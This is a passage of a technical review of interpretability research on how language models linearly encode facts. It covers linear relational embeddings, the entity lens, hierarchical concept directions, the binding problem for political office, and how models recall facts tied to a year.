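The researchers then asked the model the question itself, for example what the capital is, and checked where the lens ranked the model's answer. The median rank was about 7 for capitals, 5,000 for fathers and 30,000 for chief executives. The lens uses no information about the relation, so the model's answers serve only to score it. Across the 28 relations, the contrastive version's score had a rank correlation of 0.7355 with LRE faithfulness.

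Controlling for the number of subjects per answer or for how common the answers were hardly changed the correlation. Leaving out each type of subject in turn still gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80, so neither people nor countries alone produce the result.

In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 for GPT-J to 0.69 for Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, the logit lens, which uses no derivatives, predicted faithfulness better than the entity lens (correlations of 0.79 and 0.66). The entity lens's correlation in that model ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the neutral phrase.

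We can expect some correlation even if the explanation is wrong, because the lens and the LRE both average the same model's derivatives. Both methods would miss a fact in the vector that the later layers read in a strongly nonlinear way, so a low score on both doesn't show that the fact is absent.

As a check that doesn't use derivatives, Rohweder and colleagues let the model write freely about each subject and recorded whether the right answer came up. A city's country came up 96% of the time, an athlete's sport 69%, a person's occupation 25% and a person's father 11%. Answers that came up more often also tended to appear more often in the lens's top five, with a correlation of 0.57 across 14 relations. Capitals came up for only 29% of countries, yet the LRE for capitals is among the most faithful.

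### Where the entity lens goes wrong

The entity lens works best for relations with a moderate number of answers. When a relation has very few, the LRE does better than the lens predicts. For example, people aren't mainly "known for" being a man or a woman, so the lens ranks these words low, but the LRE only has to distinguish between two answers. When the task was to give the sex that a first name suggests, the LRE's faithfulness was 29 percentage points above the trend.

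The LRE does worse than the trend would predict when nearly every subject has its own answer. Its faithfulness for fathers is 7%, whereas the trend would put it at about 45%. Its faithfulness for mothers and chief executives is also far below the trend. So the prominence of the answer accounts for much of the variation among relations with middling faithfulness, but not for the relations on which linear maps fail most completely.

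The lens is also much better at predicting which relations are linear than which individual facts are. Within a relation, the median correlation between the answer's rank in the lens and its rank in the LRE was only 0.24. For universities and occupations, the correlation was about −0.4.

One cause is mistaken identity. The data list Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the lens's top token for him is the beginning of "whistleblower". Rohweder and colleagues think the model represents a Norwegian law firm called Thommessen instead, which is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens gives "Jewish" and "Israel", which fit a Brazilian rabbi named Henry Sobel. In such cases a map may read the vector correctly and still give the wrong occupation, because the vector represents somebody else. The same could happen with politicians who have common surnames.

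Shared first tokens are another cause. In six of the 47 relations, more than a quarter of the different answers share their first token with another answer. The LREs for presidents' birth and election years at first had a faithfulness of 1.00 on OLMo-3-7B, because the tokenizer puts a separate space token before a number and the map and the model both predicted that space. When the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

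### A comparison group of French speakers

The contrastive lens describes a subject by how it differs from the reference group, so the choice of group can make an attribute disappear. Rohweder and colleagues demonstrated this with native language, which is close to nationality. They tested 61 French speakers with four sets of eight reference people. These are the median ranks of the token "French":

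| Reference people | Contrastive lens | Noncontrastive lens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 who don't speak French | 47 | 64 |
| 4 French speakers, 4 others | 115 | 82 |
| 8 French speakers | 665 | 55 |

(The fourth set, with subjects from other relations, gave ranks of 102 and 70.)

The subtraction explains the result if each French speaker's vector contains a shared "French" part, because *s* − *sᵢ* then removes that part. For 23 people who did not speak French, the effect reversed. The French-speaking reference group worked best, with the model's answer at a median rank of about 6, compared with about 93 when the reference people did not speak French either.

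An LRE contains the same subtraction, but it also adds the anchor, which is the average answer for the reference group. If all eight reference people speak French, the anchor already favours "French". The map will then give the right answer for other French speakers almost by default, and it needs the subject vector only when somebody speaks another language.

### What the constant contributes and what the matrix contributes

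Rohweder and colleagues recombined the LREs for capitals and largest cities and found that the anchor determined which relation the map computed. They also recombined the LREs for sports and playing positions, using 24 athletes, and tried a subject term from the entity lens. Each row below shows the number of correct answers when the anchor came from the named relation.

| Anchor | With its own subject term | With the term from the paired relation | With a term from the entity lens | Anchor alone |
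|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital (22 countries) | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city (22 countries) | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position (24 athletes) | 19 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| Sport (24 athletes) | 22 | 21 | 21 | 6 |

The entity lens here is the noncontrastive version, built from the phrase "___ is known for", which doesn't mention sports or capitals. It works almost as well as the LRE's own term for athletes but recovers only about half as many answers for countries, so some of what the matrix does for countries is specific to the relation.

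Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, compared the full LRE on GPT-J with the matrix alone, without the constant. For 14 relations between forms of a word, such as singular and plural, the matrix alone was 90% faithful and the full LRE 95%. For the other relations, which included encyclopaedic facts, the scores were 40% and 61%. Facts about the world depend much more on the constant than word forms do.

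### One map for several relations

If the matrices for different relations are partly interchangeable, whole maps might be too. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ and colleagues) tests this on GPT-J by applying the linear map for each of the 47 relations to the subjects of every other relation. It scores the maps by accuracy rather than by agreement with the model.

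Most maps worked best on their own relation, but several scored above 0.7 on a different one. To see the pattern more clearly, the researchers assembled 79 relations, many of which overlap in meaning. The maps for these relations formed groups. One group includes the maps for the countries of landmarks, cities and foods, and a map for one relation in this group often worked for another. The maps for antonyms formed another group. When two groups had nothing in common, maps from one scored zero on relations from the other.

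The researchers conclude that these maps mostly extract broad properties such as "country". On this view, a map from landmarks to countries would return the country most closely linked to whatever name it receives, without representing the relation "is located in".

Several of the matches have less interesting explanations. The map for a word's first letter also works for superlatives, probably because "great" and "greatest" begin with the same token. The maps from a theorem to the mathematician it is named after, and from a computer chip to its maker, mostly repeat part of the input. The maps for the gender associated with occupations, university degrees and personal characteristics all scored around 0.65 on each other's subjects. With only two possible answers, that may be little better than always giving the more common one.

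Overlapping answers could also make relations look more alike than they are. In the original data, 18 countries appear in both the capital and largest-city relations, and for nine of them the capital is also the largest city. A perfect map for capitals would therefore get half of these largest cities right. Rohweder and colleagues avoided this by using only countries whose capital is not the largest city.

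The same work also shows how little information the maps need. The 47 full matrices have about 788 million entries. The researchers replaced these with one small shared network. It compresses the subject vector to a few dimensions, applies a mixture of small matrices, and expands the result again. The mixture depends on a vector for the relation. With 50 dimensions each for subjects and objects and eight for relations, this takes

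4,096 × (50 + 8 + 50) + 50 × 8 × 50 = 462,368

numbers. Some networks with fewer than a million did better than the 47 separate LREs, whose average score was 0.41.

That comparison favours the network, because it trained on the correct answers, while each LRE came from eight examples. On subjects left out of training, the network did at least as well as always giving the most common answer in only 34 of the 47 relations. On the larger collection, its average score for new subjects was 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving the most common answer. The maps are clearly redundant, but part of the compression result could come from fitting the training facts.

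Outside arithmetic, the network could produce maps for relations it had never seen only when the new relation was so close to a familiar one that their maps were interchangeable. This suggests that it had not learned how relations work in general. After training on relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", it produced maps for unseen additions and subtractions that were right 96% of the time. Numbers have a regular order that a network can extend, but no comparable rule leads from the map for capitals to the map for chief executives.

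All this weakens the claim that linear maps show how a model encodes specific encyclopaedic facts. A map that gives "France" for Claude Debussy may reflect his citizenship, his birthplace, his language or a general association. However, the LREs for capitals and largest cities each gave the right city for 12 of the 22 countries where the two differ, which a map for general associations could not do. Specific facts can therefore have a linear form, but so far the good examples involve well-known subjects.

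### Countries, regions and continents

Broad properties can form hierarchies. For example, a French person is also a European. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate linear map for each step of such hierarchies. For places, the steps go from a city to its country, then to a region and a continent. For people, they go from a name to an occupation such as "soccer player", then to a broader class such as "athlete".

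They inverted each map to get a direction for every category. If *o* is the vector for "Japan" as an answer and *W*† is an approximate inverse of the LRE's matrix, the direction is

*v* = *W*†(*o* − *b*)

averaged over examples and scaled to length 1. To classify a new city, they chose the country whose direction had the largest dot product with the city's vector. The maps came from places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test places were in Asia and Africa.

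In Llama 3.1 8B, this method found the right category for 68% of places and 89% of people, averaged over the levels of each hierarchy. It worked best when the inverse kept about 150 to 250 dimensions, so these hierarchies take up only a small part of the vector, though far more than a single direction.

The researchers also edited the vectors by subtracting the direction for the old category and adding the one for the new. This made the new answer more likely than the old one in 67% of cases for places and 65% for people. Hank Aaron went from baseball player to soccer player, but LeBron James remained a basketball player when they tried to make him a tennis player. In the larger Qwen3 14B, the maps classified people about as well as in Llama, but the edits worked only 25% of the time. (These figures come from a smaller set of examples that all the models knew.)

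The maps' outputs at different category levels are sometimes inconsistent. The maps placed the Chinese city of Leping in India, but also in Eastern Asia, which does not include India. They classified a dolphin as a cetacean but also as a fish. Either the broader or the narrower category can be readable when the other isn't. A probe can therefore get a person's nationality wrong even when the vector holds relevant information. For example, the vector may encode "East Asian" clearly but "Chinese" only weakly.

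### Why nationality should be easier to read than office

Nationality has nearly all the properties associated with a successful linear map. There are only about 200 countries, text about a person very often mentions their country, and the name alone often suggests it. In OLMo-3-7B, the relations closest to nationality have high faithfulness: 0.92 for native language and 0.97 for the birthplace that a name suggests.

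The same advantages make it easy for a probe to score well without reading anything about the individual. In other models, trained probes got citizenship right for only a little over half the people.

A better test would use people whose country of birth differs from their country of citizenship, just as Rohweder and colleagues used countries whose capital is not their largest city. Marie Curie, for example, was born in Warsaw and became a French citizen. If the birthplace map gives "Poland" for her and the citizenship map gives "France", the vector holds two separate facts. If both maps give the same country, they are probably reading one broad property.

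How well a linear map can read political office depends on how specific the office is. The title alone ("president" or "senator") is similar to an occupation, for which the LREs were moderately faithful, but "president of Lithuania" is far more specific. The direction of the question also matters. Going from Lithuania to the name of its president is like going from a company to its chief executive, where linear maps fail. Going from the president to the country is more like going from a landmark to its country, where they work fairly well in OLMo-3-7B.

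### Which country did the president govern?

A thought experiment shows what can go wrong even if every attribute has a perfectly readable direction. Valdas Adamkus was president of Lithuania from 1998 to 2003 and from 2004 to 2009, and before that he had been an American citizen. Suppose a model represents him as a plain sum

*a* + *l* + *p*

of the directions for "American", "Lithuanian" and "president". Now imagine a second politician who has also been a citizen of both countries, but who became president of the United States. Her vector is *a* + *l* + *p* as well. Since the two vectors are identical, no readout can tell which country each of them governed, and a nonlinear one would do no better than a linear one.

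This is a version of the *binding problem*, the problem of representing which attributes belong together. The model could use a separate direction for each combination, such as "president of Lithuania", but that would take thousands of directions.

A cheaper solution is to have two sets of country directions, one for citizenship (*c*) and one for the country governed (*g*). The two presidents then become

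Adamkus: *c*ₐ + *c*ₗ + *g*ₗ + *p*

the other: *c*ₐ + *c*ₗ + *g*ₐ + *p*

where the subscripts stand for America and Lithuania. A linear map that responds only to the *g* directions now gives the right country for both. With 200 countries and 50 offices, this takes only 450 directions. It fails again for somebody who was president of one country and served as a minister in another, because the sum doesn't show which office goes with which country.

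Linear reading is still possible despite the binding problem, but it requires more than one general set of country directions. It therefore matters whether linear maps extract a shared "country" property. If they do, the maps for citizenship and for the country governed would give the same answer for Adamkus. Ordinary accuracy scores would hardly reveal this, because most presidents are citizens only of the country they govern.

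### Facts that depend on the year

Adamkus was president in 2001 and in 2005, but not at the end of 2003. Simply adding a vector for the year to his own would not help the model get this right. Suppose the vector for person *x* in year *t* is *uₓ* + *yₜ*, and let *w* be the readout direction for "president". Moving from 2001 to the end of 2003 then changes the score by

*w*·(*y*₂₀₀₃ − *y*₂₀₀₁)

which doesn't depend on the person. A change large enough to remove Adamkus from office would lower the score of every other president by the same amount.

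In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied how real models handle such facts. They used prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer is Real Madrid but becomes Juventus if the year is changed to 2020. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and kept only cases in which the model answered correctly for both years.

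The main experiment used the prompt for 2020 but replaced the vector at the last token of the name with the one from the prompt for 2010. This raised the score of the 2010 answer and lowered the score of the 2020 answer, while the scores of the subject's answers for other years hardly changed. The vector at the name therefore depends on the year, and the model uses the difference.

Niwa and colleagues then tested whether the year adds the same vector for every subject. Replacing the real change with a shared offset estimated from other subjects recovered at most about a quarter of the effect. Most of the change is therefore specific to the subject, as it must be for the model to give the right answer for each person.

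The model has a second route. When Niwa and colleagues stopped the name from attending to the year in the early and middle layers, the right answer became less likely. Stopping the last position in the prompt from attending to the year had a similar effect, but from the middle layers onwards. The model uses both routes for most questions, and their contributions add up.

The vector at the name could reflect the year because the year came first in all these prompts. In "Valdas Adamkus, in 2003, was", the model processes the name before the year, so the vector at the name must either represent his whole career or leave the relevant role to be determined at later positions. A linear map applied to that vector could at best recover that he was president at some time.

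In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested dated facts, including those about political office, sports teams and chief executives, with prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was". They found two attention heads in Llama 2 7B that matter for dated facts but not for timeless ones. Switching both off lowered the average probability of the right answer from 29.7% to 25.6% for dated facts, but hardly changed it for timeless ones (61.8% to 61.7%).

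With these heads turned off, Llama 2 more often favoured a South Korean president from the wrong year, especially around the changes of president in 2003 and 2008. The correct answer kept most of its probability, so other parts of the model must also help to select the right year. The subject of these prompts is the country, so they test how the model finds a president's name, not whether a politician's own vector contains the office.
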